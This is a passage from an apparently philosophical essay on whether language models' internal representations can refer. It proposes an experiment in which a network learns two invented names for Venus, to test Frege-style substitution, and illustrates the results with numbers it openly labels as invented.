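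That comparison suggests that a network might refer to things through its internal representations rather than its words. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière take this approach in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that historical and causal relations to the world can give some models' internal representations a referent, even if the models have learned only from text. Their account relies heavily on training with human feedback, though they allow that some models could achieve reference without it in limited domains. They do not claim that these models understand language.

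This second route matters more for the substitution test, because the test is about what happens inside the network. If neither route works, the experiments still measure whether a network treats names that people use for the same thing as equivalent. But if the network separated those names, that would be a fact about how it processes words, not evidence that it has two contents for Venus.

### A planet with two new names

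An experimenter could invent two names for Venus, "Tavo" and "Relin", and make each a single token. These would work better than "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", because much of the text that contains both of those names is about the fact that they name one planet. She collects sentences that people have written about Venus and removes all other mentions of the planet from the training text. She then replaces "Venus" with "Tavo" in sentences about the evening sky and with "Relin" in sentences about the morning sky. She also replaces "Jupiter" with a third new word, "Mirel", and makes all three words occur equally often.

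After training, she teaches the network under the name "Tavo" that a probe called Kestrel will visit the planet, using sentences in both orders because of the reversal curse. She then asks which of five probes will visit Tavo, Relin and Mirel. Mirel shows how much the lesson spills over to any planet. The amount of genuine transfer is

transfer = (rise for Relin − rise for Mirel) ÷ (rise for Tavo − rise for Mirel)

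where each rise is the increase in the probability of "Kestrel". The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Stage | Tavo | Relin | Mirel | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| After the lesson | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| After further sentences saying that Tavo is Relin | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the probabilities for Relin and Mirel have both risen by 0.1, so nothing has transferred. In the third, transfer is (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.83. As a check, she could teach another copy of the network that Tavo is Mirel. The fact about Kestrel should then transfer to Mirel instead. She should also repeat the lesson with many facts, because an average transfer of 0.5 could mean that half the facts transfer completely or that all of them transfer halfway.

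This pattern would be a good imitation of a Frege case. It would show that the network has two vehicles for Venus, which it uses together only after learning that there is one planet. But Frege and Fodor would both predict it, Frege because the names have different senses and Fodor because they are different symbols. To decide between two contents and one content under two vehicles, the experimenter needs measurements on which the two descriptions differ:

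| Measurement | One content, two vehicles | Two contents |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new network in which every sentence with "Tavo" has a twin with "Relin", and repeat the lesson without any identity sentence | The fact still does not transfer | The fact transfers, because only the different sentences kept the names apart |
| Tell the original network, before it learns the identity, that the bright evening body in all those sentences was really Jupiter, and ask how long a year is on each planet | The answers for Tavo and Relin change together or not at all | Tavo's year changes to Jupiter's 12 years, and Relin's stays at Venus's 225 days |
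| Repeat the question about years, but replace the activations for "Tavo" with those for "Relin" | The answer does not change | The answer changes from 12 years to 225 days |

The first measurement has a weakness, because two names that occur in exactly the same sentences will probably have similar activations. A fact could spread from one to the other through this overlap, as it might between two very similar planets. The question about years is better evidence because it tests what each name's reference depends on. If correcting a mistake about the evening sky changes only what "Tavo" stands for, the network picks out the planet in two ways, close to what Frege meant by two modes of presentation. The swap checks that the difference comes from how the network represents the names and not from other words in the prompt.

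Even these results would show a difference in content only to someone who thinks that a way of picking out a planet is part of a name's content. A two-factor theorist could accept that assumption, but Fodor, who could not, would say that the network has two symbols for Venus and different beliefs attached to each.
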